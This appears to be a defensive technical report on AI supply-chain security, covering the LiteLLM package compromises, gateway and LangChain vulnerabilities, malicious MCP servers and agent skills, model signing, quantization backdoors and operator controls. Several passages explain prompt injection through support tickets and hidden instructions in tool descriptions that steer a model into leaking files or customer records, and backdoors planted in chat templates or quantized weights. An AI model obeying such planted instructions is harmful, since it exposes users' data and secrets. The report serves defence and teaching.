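The first compromise began with Trivy, an open-source program from the company Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Developers often run it in a *build pipeline*, a series of automatic steps that test, package and publish their code. A pipeline needs passwords for some of these steps, so a malicious program inside it can steal them. The attack proceeded roughly as follows:

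1. On 19 March, a group known as TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how the group also changed the existing version labels of Trivy's add-on for GitHub so that they pointed to the malicious version. A project that asked for an old, trusted label then got the new code.
2. LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy. Its script installed whatever version was newest, without pinning one or checking a hash, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*.
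3. The malicious scanner collected credentials, apparently including a token that allowed its holder to publish LiteLLM on PyPI.
4. On 24 March, the attackers used this access to upload two versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, straight to PyPI. They bypassed the project's pipeline and left its public source code unchanged.

The link between steps 2 and 3 is likely but not fully established. The PyPI advisory, which Openwall (2026) reproduces, attributes the stolen token to Trivy, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the project believes this too. But according to JFrog, LiteLLM installed Trivy through Apt, a Linux package manager, and BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* does not list Apt among the channels that delivered the malicious scanner. It describes a download from GitHub or a Docker image as more likely, and says that nobody has confirmed which machine leaked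 the token.

### Two ways to start the malware

In version 1.82.7, the attackers put malware in `proxy_server.py`, the gateway's main file, so it started as soon as a program imported that file.

Version 1.82.8 added a second method, a file called `litellm_init.pth`. Whenever Python starts, it reads the files ending in `.pth` in the folder where it keeps installed packages. These files mainly list extra folders where Python should look for code, but Python also executes any line that begins with `import`. The malware therefore started with every Python program in that environment, including programs that never used LiteLLM.

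The second method also exposed the attack. The malware launched another Python process, and that process read the same `.pth` file and launched another, until the computer ran out of memory. This happened to a developer named McMahon, who traced the problem to the new package. His report at FutureSearch (2026) spread within the hour, although hundreds of bot comments soon flooded the discussion on LiteLLM's GitHub page.

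The malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys (which give access to other computers) and anything stored in environment variables. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the malware also tried to spread through Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, and installed a back door that could fetch more malware.

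LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, while Snyk says PyPI blocked them after about three hours. Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates* puts their final removal at 16:00. LiteLLM advised everyone who had installed or upgraded the package before then to check their version.

LiteLLM's official Docker image was not affected because its makers had pinned every dependency to a fixed version and did not install LiteLLM from the affected PyPI packages. A company could have got the malware if it built its own image during the hours those packages were available and installed the latest LiteLLM. A developer who had never chosen LiteLLM could also have got the malware through another package. SOCRadar names DSPy, MLflow, CrewAI, OpenHands and Arize Phoenix as packages that could install LiteLLM as an unpinned transitive dependency.

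A later attack did not affect LiteLLM. On 11 May, researchers found malicious code in `mistralai`, the French company Mistral's package for calling its models. LiteLLM did not use the package because it sends its requests to Mistral directly over HTTP.

### How many organisations did the March attack reach?

Estimates put the number of exposed organisations at about 2,500, but they don't establish how many were broken into. In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK, another security company, estimated close to 2,500 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The domains include those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Cisco. A company's name may appear in such an archive because of a single contractor's build server, and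 its presence doesn't show that anyone used the stolen credentials.

Much of this exposure also had little to do with LiteLLM. SOCRadar treats the release of the two malicious versions as the last stage of a five-day theft that began with Trivy, and says that 95 per cent of the affected organisations were exposed before the versions appeared. If that is right, only about

$$0.05 \times 2{,}500 = 125$$

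organisations were first exposed on or after 24 March. Some of the others could have lost further credentials through LiteLLM. Headlines such as eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) therefore credit LiteLLM with a total that mostly belongs to Trivy, although that article's text says only that the attack "may have exposed" credentials.

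### October 2026: the official pipeline publishes malware

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. It separated the stages of the pipeline, began signing its Docker images and adopted trusted publishing, in which PyPI checks that a release comes from an approved pipeline instead of relying on a long-lived password. Only an account tied to one laptop in the office could approve a release. Even so, on 21 October the new pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

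LiteLLM published its analysis of the cause on 23 October. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* quotes from it, and IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* gives further details of the release itself. Together they describe this sequence:

1. On 27 May, somebody at LiteLLM accidentally put a configuration file in a public repository. It contained the master key to an installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental product. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key.
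2. The platform used a GitHub token to propose code changes. Instead of a limited token made for this task, it had the personal token of one of the organisation's owners.
3. On 10 October, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and take the token, which gave access to all of LiteLLM's repositories.
4. The attacker added code that ran in the build pipelines and collected secrets from them. This produced the tokens of two more engineers.
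5. On 21 October, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the protection on the release code and changed the code so that it fetched LiteLLM from `Berri-AI/litellm`. The real repository is `BerriAI/litellm`, without the first hyphen.
6. One stolen account started the release, and another approved it. The attacker used a third to delete the records of what the pipeline had done.

The approval in step 6 would have been harder to get a few days earlier. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule about the office laptop so that two engineers could deliver daily fixes to customers. After that, any two engineers could start and approve a release between them, and the attacker had the tokens to act as two of them.

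| Control | How the attacker got past it |
|---|---|
| Approval from an account tied to one laptop | LiteLLM had relaxed the rule earlier that week |
| A second engineer's approval | The attacker had several engineers' tokens |
| Protection against changes to the release code | The owner's token could switch it off |
| Trusted publishing and signed images | The approved pipeline published and signed the malicious files |

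In its first report, on 21 October, LiteLLM said the attacker had to overcome "multiple independent security controls". The later analysis suggests the controls were less independent than that. One owner's token could disable the protection on the release code and also helped the attacker get the tokens needed for the approval.

The first report also explained the stolen tokens differently. It suggested that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had in some situations included a user's GitHub token in a response, which an internal LiteLLM server had then logged. Help Net Security and IT-Administrator repeated this theory. LiteLLM has since added a note that says some of its early assumptions were wrong and points readers to the analysis of 23 October.

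### What the October release did

The malicious version was on PyPI from 11:39 UTC until about 13:20, and the malicious Docker images were available until 14:20. This time the attackers had also replaced the official images behind the labels `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`, so a server that pulled the current stable image got the malware. LiteLLM says customers who used its private registry for enterprise releases were not affected.

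The security company Wiz puts the number of PyPI downloads at about 49,000, as The Vanguard USA reports. Another security company, Socket, estimates that LiteLLM normally has about 23 million downloads a week. If these were spread evenly, the 101 minutes would account for

$$\frac{23{,}000{,}000}{7 \times 24} \times \frac{101}{60} \approx 230{,}000$$

downloads. On this rough estimate, only about a fifth of the downloads in that period were of the malicious version. Many of the others probably came from projects that had pinned an older one. The number of victims is probably well below 49,000 too, since build servers inflate download counts.

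As in March, the malware ran whenever a Python program started. Besides the usual cloud and database credentials, it looked for the login files of the programming agents Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor, and tried to read the database table where LiteLLM stores provider keys. Socket's researchers caution that the code shows what the attackers wanted, not that they got it from any particular gateway. Removing the package with `pip`, Python's usual tool for this, would have started the malware again because `pip` itself runs in Python, so LiteLLM told users to delete the malware's files from the command line first.

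About four and a half hours after the malware sent off the data, Wiz saw the attackers testing stolen Amazon credentials and checking which models they could reach through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. By then, removing the package would not have protected a company that was still using the same credentials.

### Ordinary flaws in the gateway

An attacker can exploit a gateway's own flaws to get in without publishing malware. LiteLLM fixed several such flaws in 2026, partly because it hired the security company Veria Labs to audit the gateway after the March attack.

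| Flaw | What the attacker needs | What the attacker could do | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35030 | A gateway with one optional login method switched on | Get past the login | 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-35029 | Any account | Change the gateway's settings and run code | 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-42208 | A way to send the gateway a request | Interfere with its database | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-42271 | Any valid key | Run commands on the server | 1.83.7 |
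| CVE-2026-59823 | Any account | Have provider keys sent to an outside server | 1.83.9 |
| CVE-2026-48710 (BadHost) | Direct network access and certain settings | Reach management functions without a key | 1.84.0 |

CVE-2026-42271 comes from the way gateways connect to tools. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced, lets a model use tools offered by separate programs called MCP servers. Some of these servers run on the same machine as the application, which starts them with a command given in their configuration. LiteLLM had a preview function that accepted such a configuration and started the server to test it, so anyone with a valid key could make LiteLLM run any command. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities.

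On 15 April, the security company OX Security described the same weakness in Anthropic's own MCP software. LiteLLM replied that outsiders could not exploit it on its gateway because they would need a key. That protection depended on the key check, but CVE-2026-42208 was a flaw in the code that verifies keys, and the BadHost flaw in Starlette could let a request avoid the check. A gateway that had not been updated could have all three flaws.

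The security company Check Point described CVE-2026-35029 and CVE-2026-59823 in October. The first let a user with read-only access reach administrator functions and use them to read files on the server, replace the administrator's password or make the gateway download and run a program. The second let a user choose where LiteLLM sent a request. LiteLLM still attached the provider's key, so a user who gave their own server's address received the key.

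ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* calls both flaws critical, but TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* gives them severity scores of 8.7 (high) and 5.3 (medium). LiteLLM listed the first as fixed in version 1.83.0, released at the end of March, and the first version with both fixes was 1.83.9. An operator who kept LiteLLM up to date would have had neither flaw by 21 October, but could have got the malware by installing the newest version that day.

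Most of the flaws in the table are failures to check who is making a request or what they are allowed to do. Check Point describes the two flaws it reported as well-understood errors with established remedies. Web developers have dealt with such errors for decades. These errors do more damage in a gateway because a single account can lead to the keys for every provider.

LiteLLM plans to distribute fixes for its most severe flaws through a private registry before it publishes them. It argues that attackers can now use AI agents to work out an attack from a public fix before most users have installed the fix. The delay would give the registry's customers time to update. Everyone else would run a vulnerable version for longer without knowing it, and an attacker who got into the registry could study the fixes before their public release. Whether this makes users safer overall will depend on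 how long LiteLLM waits and who has access.

### How a model's output reaches a dangerous function

An orchestration library acts on a model's output, so its developers have to decide which parts of the output are data and which are instructions. An early version of LangChain had a component for arithmetic that prompted the model to write a short Python program and then ran it. If a user asked for something other than arithmetic, the model could write a program to do that instead, and LangChain would run it (CVE-2023-29374).

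In December 2025, the security company Cyata reported a less obvious flaw, CVE-2025-68664, in LangChain's core package. LangChain saves its objects, such as messages and prompts, in JSON, which unlike pickle holds only data. But LangChain marked saved objects with a special key, `lc`, and rebuilt them when it read that key. The functions that saved data did not check whether data from outside contained the same key.

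In the shop's application, an attack could work like this:

1. A customer writes a support ticket with hidden instructions for the model.
2. The model follows them and places a structure containing the `lc` key in the extra data that accompanies its reply.
3. LangChain saves the reply, for example to keep a history of the conversation.
4. When LangChain loads the reply again, it takes the structure for one of its own objects and builds it.

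LangChain accepted only classes from approved packages, so the attacker couldn't build any Python object they wanted, as they could with pickle. But some of the approved classes contacted an outside server as soon as LangChain created an object from them. LangChain also filled in secrets from environment variables by default, so an attacker could combine the two features to obtain a password. The attack worked only if the structure arrived in one of the fields for extra data and the application saved and reloaded it. Putting the structure in the ticket's visible text wasn't enough, because LangChain saves ordinary text as text.

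The flaw has a severity score of 9.3. LangChain fixed it in versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81 of the package, which mark outside data so that it can't be mistaken for an object. The new versions also no longer read secrets from the environment unless a developer turns this on. A model that was better at resisting hidden instructions would have made the attack harder, but only a change in LangChain could remove the flaw.

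Langflow, a program for building language-model applications by connecting blocks on a screen, had a flaw that attackers could exploit without using a model. Users can write their own blocks in Python, and Langflow checks the code for errors first. Before version 1.3.0, anyone who could reach the server could submit code for this check without logging in (CVE-2025-3248, severity 9.8).

The check was supposed to define the submitted functions without running them. But when Python defines a function, it evaluates some parts of the definition, such as the default values of the function's inputs. An attacker could put a command there, and Langflow would run it during the check. The security company Horizon3.ai published the details in April 2025, and CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 5 May. Trend Micro later reported that attackers were using it to add Langflow servers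 to a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers.

### Tools and skills that agents install

A tool can harm the application even if the gateway and the library have no flaws, because it acts on the user's behalf. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported a malicious MCP server called `postmark-mcp`, which let agents send email. Its first 15 versions worked as described, but the next added a line that sent the server's developer a hidden copy of every message. The agent had permission to send email and was using the tool as intended, so its behaviour would not have looked wrong.

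A tool can influence the model even if the model never calls it, because the model reads the MCP server's description of each tool when choosing which to use. Invariant Labs showed in 2025 that a description can contain hidden instructions, for example to read a private file and pass its contents as an input to a harmless-looking calculation. The user may see only the tool's name. If the shop's assistant had such a tool alongside its ticket database, the description could include an instruction to look up customer records and put them in a search query.

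*Skills* are simpler to make than MCP servers. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent uses for a particular task. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer, became popular in early 2026, and its users share skills through a public catalogue called ClawHub. Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills there and reported on 1 February that 341 were malicious and that 335 of those appeared to belong to one campaign.

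The campaign's skills were advertised as helping with popular tasks, such as tracking cryptocurrency prices, but their instructions required the user to install another program first. On Apple computers, this was Atomic Stealer, a known password-stealing program. The attack resembles the fake Privacy Filter on Hugging Face, which also relied on people running a script, but here an agent could read the instructions and follow them or recommend them to its user.

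About 12 per cent of the skills were malicious, compared with 22 repositories per million in Düzgün's search of GGUF models. These rates are a poor measure of relative danger, because one group supplied nearly all the malicious skills and a small, new catalogue is easy to flood. However, an installed skill gets more power than a model file in safetensors. OpenClaw can read files, run commands and use the accounts its owner has connected to it, and a skill can include instructions to do any of these things.

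## What do signatures and bills of materials prove?

A valid signature on a model shows that its files haven't changed since the holder of a particular key or account signed them. A *bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software or a model. Its accuracy depends on whoever compiled it, and neither it nor a signature shows that a model is safe.

Someone who calls a model "verified" could be making any of four claims:

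| Claim | What can support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| These are the bytes the publisher released | A hash from the publisher, or a signature | The publisher may have released something harmful |
| This person or organisation released them | A signature tied to an identity | A thief may have used the account |
| They came from these inputs by this process | A signed build record, a repeat of the process or a cryptographic proof | The inputs may be harmful, or the record may leave some out |
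| They are safe | None of these tools | Tests can find problems but can't rule out a hidden trigger |

Open-OSS, the account that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter in May 2026, could have signed its files under its own name. The signature would have correctly shown that Open-OSS released them, but it would have protected only users who checked whether the signer was OpenAI.

### How a publisher signs a model

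The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a library for signing models in April 2025, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025). The file format followed in June. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how one signature can cover a model's weights, settings and tokenizer together. Publishers can use keys they already have, but the usual route goes through Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software:

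1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and puts the hashes in a list, the *manifest*.
2. The program creates a new pair of keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking. The publisher logs in with an existing account, for instance at Google or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the public key to that account. The certificate typically expires after about ten minutes.
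3. The program signs the manifest with the private key, which it then no longer needs.
4. It sends the signature and the certificate to a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to change old ones. The log returns a proof that it holds the entry.
5. The publisher uploads the signature and the proof next to the model.
6. Before loading the model, the user's program hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest. It also checks the signature, the log's proof and the name of the account in the certificate.

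Because the private key is needed only once, the publisher has no long-lived key to lose. Someone who takes over the publisher's account can still sign, but the signature appears in the log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents the log as a safeguard against a rogue employee who releases a model in the company's name. The safeguard works only if the company watches the log for signatures it didn't make.

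In step 6, the user has to know which account the signature should come from. The shop could look that up on the model maker's own website. If it accepted any valid signature, it would also accept a stranger's.

The manifest also has to include every file that affects the model's behaviour. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers often sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave out templates and settings. An attacker could then add a backdoor to the chat template without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole bundle, and checking the signature when the model runs, would have prevented the attack the paper tested.

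### The case for signing, and how few publishers do it

In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. Browsers had no easy way to spot a false certificate. The response was Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs where website owners can look for certificates they never requested. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, propose the same approach for models. They argue that it would let publishers discover attacks and let users confirm that they got the same files as everyone else, though they don't expect it to prevent attacks.

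The paper also considers the objections that other problems are more urgent, that the tools are still changing too fast, and that signing would cost too much. Its measurements largely answer the last one. Hashing accounts for most of the cost, so the library splits large files into chunks $C_1, \ldots, C_n$, hashes them separately and then hashes the results:

$$h = H\big(H(C_1)\,\|\,\cdots\,\|\,H(C_n)\big),$$

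where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two strings. On a server with 128 virtual processors, hashing and signing the 30-gigabyte repository of Llama-3.1-8B took 1.5 seconds. The 2.3 terabytes of Llama-3.1-405B took 32 minutes, mainly because the server had to read them from disk. Apart from the hashing, checking a signature took about 6 milliseconds.

The urgency of signing depends on the type of attack. Most of the malicious uploads found on Hugging Face in 2026 came from accounts with no established reputation, and those accounts could have signed their own files. Signing helps more when an attacker replaces a trusted model. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a 2023 search that found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, some of which could have let a thief replace trusted models.

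Few publishers have signed their models. Hugging Face lets uploaders sign their changes with keys they manage themselves, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found such signatures on fewer than 2 per cent of models. PyPI dropped support for similar signatures in 2023, partly because few people used them and many could not be verified. By contrast, Maven Central, a catalogue of Java packages, accepts only signed packages.

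A hub could increase the number of signed models by signing each one during upload. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Google's hub Kaggle in which the hub confirms the uploader's identity, obtains the certificate and displays the result. This is much easier for uploaders, but it makes the signature depend on the hub's accounts. Someone who stole an account could get a valid signature. So could someone who registered a deleted account's name, if the certificate identified the account only by name.

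The 2 per cent figure predates the OpenSSF format, and the newer evidence covers individual adopters rather than a whole hub. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found in July that operators still have to arrange signature checks themselves when a server downloads a model. Red Hat distributes a tool that can check signatures before a server starts, but it covers only the workloads that operators have labelled for it. The signing library was still labelled "alpha" in its October 2025 release, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025).

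### Why the parent's signature doesn't cover the quantized copy

Suppose the company that fine-tuned the shop's model signed its 16-bit files. The 4-bit version contains different bytes, so the company's signature doesn't apply to it. The stranger who made the 4-bit version could sign it, which would show who released it. But as Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, a dishonest converter can sign a backdoored file just as easily.

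To connect the two versions, somebody has to repeat the conversion and compare the results. Liu and Tsai write it as

$$Q = \mathcal{T}(W, \theta, C, M; E).$$

$Q$ is the quantized file, and $W$ is the full-precision weights. $\theta$ is the recipe, which sets the precision for each part of the model. $C$ is the calibration data the quantization program uses to determine which weights matter most. $M$ covers the tokenizer, chat template and other settings, and $E$ is the computing environment, including the version of the quantization program and how its developers compiled it.

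The environment matters because processors can round the same calculation differently. To calculate $a \times b + c$, a processor can round the product and then the sum, or round only at the end. In $1.3 \times 1.3 + 0.055$ with two significant digits, the product is 1.69. Rounding it to 1.7 first gives a sum of 1.755, which rounds to 1.8, while the unrounded product gives 1.745, which rounds to 1.7. Quantization programs use calculations like this to choose rounding steps for blocks of weights, so two honest people with different processors can end up with different files.

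In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, excluding two that had no weight file. None of the remaining 198 recorded the conversion environment, and GGUF has no field for it. Only 19 model cards named the llama.cpp release used for the conversion. The full-precision weights and calibration data were available for at most 148 repositories.

The researchers then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories by one well-known converter. They reproduced only one from the information on the model cards. With the exact recipe and the right compiler setting, they matched seven on ordinary PC processors and five on Apple processors. They never matched the eighth file, which came from an older release of llama.cpp.

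An attempt to recreate the calibration data also failed. It used the same model, text and release as the converter, but none of the 186 sets of values matched exactly. Quantizing with the recreated data changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A converter therefore has to publish the exact calibration file for others to be able to reproduce the quantized model.

A useful signed statement from the stranger would contain the recipe, the environment, and hashes of the company's weights, the calibration file, the template and other settings. The shop, or anyone else with the original weights, could then repeat the conversion and expect the same bytes. A group of independent checkers could post their results in a public log so that users don't each have to repeat the conversion. Liu and Tsai also recommend a compiler setting that prevents the rounding difference. In their test, it had no measurable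 effect on quality, but llama.cpp's developers had not made it the default by September.

Accepting a near match would be risky. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a dishonest converter could hide about two million small changes among the differences that computers produce in honest conversions. Liu and Tsai used a few well-chosen changes to make a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and their statistical checks didn't detect them. Repeating only part of the conversion doesn't help much. If a converter alters a single block of weights, a check of 1 per cent of the blocks has a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

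Even an exact match can't expose weights that their maker designed to turn harmful in quantization, because the converter's statement is then true.

Adapters cause a related problem because a server may load one on top of a base model only when a request needs it, so no single file contains the complete model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists such combinations among the difficulties of signing. The server can check the signatures on the adapter and the base model, but neither signature covers the combination.

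### Proving how somebody trained a model

Checking training by repetition is much harder than checking a conversion. Suppose the maker of the shop's base model trained its 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter and token, so the total is

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}.$$

A checker would need the same computing power, all the training data and an environment that rounds numbers the same way. Most companies would not hand over the data.

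Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a less demanding first step, in which the company publishes a *commitment* to its data. The company hashes each document, then hashes the results together in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains at the top of the tree. It can later prove that a particular document is in the set by revealing only the hashes along one path. For 100 million documents in a balanced tree, a proof needs about $\log_2 10^8 \approx 27$ hashes. The scheme adds random values and a secret ordering so that a proof reveals nothing about the other documents, and it also lets the company prove that a document is absent. Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and each proof took a tiny fraction of a second.

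Such a proof of absence covers only an exact document, so a company that had trained on a copy with one extra space could truthfully prove that the original wasn't in its set. A bigger weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that nothing verifies that the company trained on the collection it committed to.

Closing that gap would take a proof of the training itself. Under a 2023 proposal, the company gives a checker a record of the training run, but the checker also needs the training data. A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids this by showing that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers in it, but producing one takes far more computation than the calculation itself. In 2025, Meiklejohn and colleagues knew of no method that could handle large models with a reasonable amount of computation. They suggest that a company could instead train in a *trusted execution environment*,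 hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Users would then have to trust the hardware's maker.

More recent research mostly proves something narrower. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that cover each training step and presents adapters as the natural starting point, because most of the model stays fixed. Other proofs establish only a property of the finished model. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a company commits to its finished weights before an auditor picks test texts, so it can't adjust the model after seeing them. The company then proves how well the model scores on those texts. The proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the operations that the researchers benchmarked. It doesn't show what data the company used or how it trained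 the model.

Even a complete proof of how a model was trained wouldn't show that the model is safe. An honest company could unknowingly train on poisoned documents and still correctly prove every step of the training.

### Build records and trusted publishing

For ordinary software, a *build attestation* is a signed record of how a machine turned source code into a package. The main standard is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the record names the builder and contains the instructions, parameters, environment variables and hashes of the dependencies. Google (2023) proposed using SLSA for models too, because a signature alone doesn't show how a model was made. In 2025, Google made its claims for model signing conditional on the assumption that nobody has compromised the machines that train the model.

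PyPI's *trusted publishing* also depends on the machine that makes the release. It works like this:

1. A package's owner tells PyPI which code repository, and which automated workflow in it, may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, its host, such as GitHub, gives it a signed statement that names the repository and the workflow.
3. PyPI checks the statement and returns a token that expires within minutes.
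4. The workflow uses the token to upload the package.

This protects a project against a thief who has copied an old publishing token, provided the owner has revoked all such tokens. It would have made the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM harder, because that attack apparently relied on a stolen PyPI token. It might not have stopped the attack, though, because a malicious program running inside the publishing job can request a new token and use it immediately.

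An attacker who controls the approved workflow doesn't need to steal a token. The repository, workflow and signature are all genuine, so PyPI has no reason to refuse the upload. LiteLLM's own pipeline published malware this way in October. An attestation from that pipeline would correctly name it as the builder. The attestation could help investigators if it also listed an unfamiliar source repository, but only if somebody compared the list with the repositories the project normally uses.

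An independent rebuild offers better protection. If another organisation builds the package on its own machines from source code it has reviewed, an attacker who controls only the official pipeline can't make a tampered package match the rebuild. The comparison requires a build that produces the same bytes each time. According to Liu and Tsai, the volunteers behind the Linux distribution Debian have achieved this for more than 96 per cent of packages in one of its releases. An attacker who adds malware to the source code before the review can still get it through.

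### What a bill of materials contains

When a malicious version of LiteLLM appears, a company with hundreds of applications needs to know which ones include it. With a bill of materials for each application, the company can find out in minutes. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, were first designed for ordinary software and list each component's name, version, supplier, licence, hash and dependencies.

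CycloneDX and SPDX both now have fields for models. A CycloneDX file can include a model card with the architecture, task, datasets, test results and known limitations, and it has a separate field for a component's ancestors. The AI profile of SPDX 3.0 has fields for the type of model, its training, hyperparameters, energy use, limitations and safety risk, and can link a model to the datasets used to train and test it. Cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries have been working on a shared list of what a bill of materials for an AI system should contain.

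Many of these fields would stay empty if a program filled them in from a model hub. The figures below come from different samples, so they give only a rough picture.

| Entry | How much of it hub data can supply |
|---|---|
| File hashes | All, since anyone who has the files can compute them |
| Parent model | About 69% of the parents that Chen and colleagues identified among popular text models |
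| Training datasets | Named for 7.1% of models, according to Jewitt and colleagues |
| Release of the quantization program | Named for 19 of 198 popular GGUF repositories, according to Liu and Tsai |
| Environment for quantization | None of the same 198 |

An entry in a bill of materials can be wrong. In an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif criticises both formats for recording a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. A supplier can sign the whole list, but the signature shows only who vouches for it. If the supplier copied a wrong `base_model` entry from the hub, the signed list contains the same error.

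A list also misses whatever its author didn't look for, such as the copy of FFmpeg inside OpenCV.

### What European law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, requires manufacturers of most software and connected devices on the EU market to produce bills of materials. They must also exercise due diligence over third-party components, including open-source ones, and report any vulnerability they find in a component to its maintainer. These duties apply from 11 December 2027.

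The duty to report attacks came earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

The bill of materials must cover at least the product's top-level dependencies, and the manufacturer doesn't have to publish it. A company that sold the shop's assistant as a product would therefore have to list vLLM, but it could leave out the FFmpeg copy two layers further down. The Act doesn't prescribe any fields for a model's parent or training data. The shop would probably not count as a manufacturer, because it runs the assistant on its own servers and doesn't sell it. A hobbyist who quantizes models and gives them away probably wouldn't count as one either.

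The EU's AI Act has separate rules for providers of *general-purpose models*, which can perform many tasks. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model's weights are public and its licence is free and open, the first two duties don't apply, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had powers to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

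Anyone who modifies such a model can become a provider too. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this generally happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold for models without systemic risk is a third of $10^{23}$ operations. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

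For the shop's base model, a third of the original training would be $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations. A company that fine-tuned it on 100 million tokens would use

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{8} = 4.8 \times 10^{18},$$

which is 50,000 times less. Quantization needs little or no training. Under this rule, neither the company nor the stranger would have to document what they did to the model, although either of them could have given it a backdoor.

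## How should an operator limit the harm from one bad component?

An operator should assume that an attacker may one day control any single component, and limit what each one can reach. The shop can't inspect eight billion weights or read every package that LangChain installs, but it can decide which machines vLLM may contact, how long a stolen key works and which orders the assistant may look up. The table covers the failure of each of the application's layers in turn.

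| Layer and assumed compromise | What the attacker could reach | Controls | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model files: the repository contains a hostile file | Everything the loading program can reach | A format without code, a fixed revision, conversion and tests on isolated machines, an internal copy | Backdoors in the weights, bugs in the loader |
| vLLM: an attacker runs code on the server | Prompts and answers, the hub token, other machines on the network | No internet access, no hub token, connections only from LiteLLM | Conversations in progress, false answers |
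| LiteLLM: the shop installs a malicious release | Provider keys, logged conversations, tool requests | Short-lived keys, spending limits at the provider, a list of permitted addresses | Use of the models until the keys expire, altered messages |
| LangChain and the shop's code: a transitive dependency is malicious | The gateway key, the search key, the database password | Pinned hashes, a wait before new releases, a narrow database account | Records of customers who are using the assistant |
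| Search tool and ticket database: a manipulated model asks for the wrong record | Any customer's record | A permission check in the ticket service, read-only access | The current customer's own records, misleading replies |

### Preparing the model away from the server

The shop should choose weights in safetensors, fix the repository to one commit and leave `trust_remote_code` off. If the model exists only as a pickle file, somebody has to open that file once to convert it. The shop can do this on a disposable virtual machine that holds no passwords and has no connection to its other systems:

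1. The machine downloads the pinned files. The shop records their hashes and then cuts the machine off from the internet.
2. A program converts the weights to safetensors and, if necessary, quantizes them.
3. The shop copies only the new weights, the settings and the chat template to a clean machine, also without secrets or internet access, and deletes the first one. Hostile code in the pickle file could otherwise falsify the tests.
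4. On the clean machine, the shop tests the exact combination of 4-bit weights, template and adapter that customers will use, and reads any differences between the template and the base model's.
5. It stores the approved files and their hashes in an internal registry, and vLLM loads the model from there.

A malware scan before step 2 takes little effort, but the shop should still use the isolation even if the scan finds nothing. Hostile code could also have altered the weights during conversion, and tests may miss a change that takes effect only when triggered.

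An operator's internal copy of a model stays the same if the uploader deletes or replaces the original, but the operator has to keep checking the model's page for warnings.

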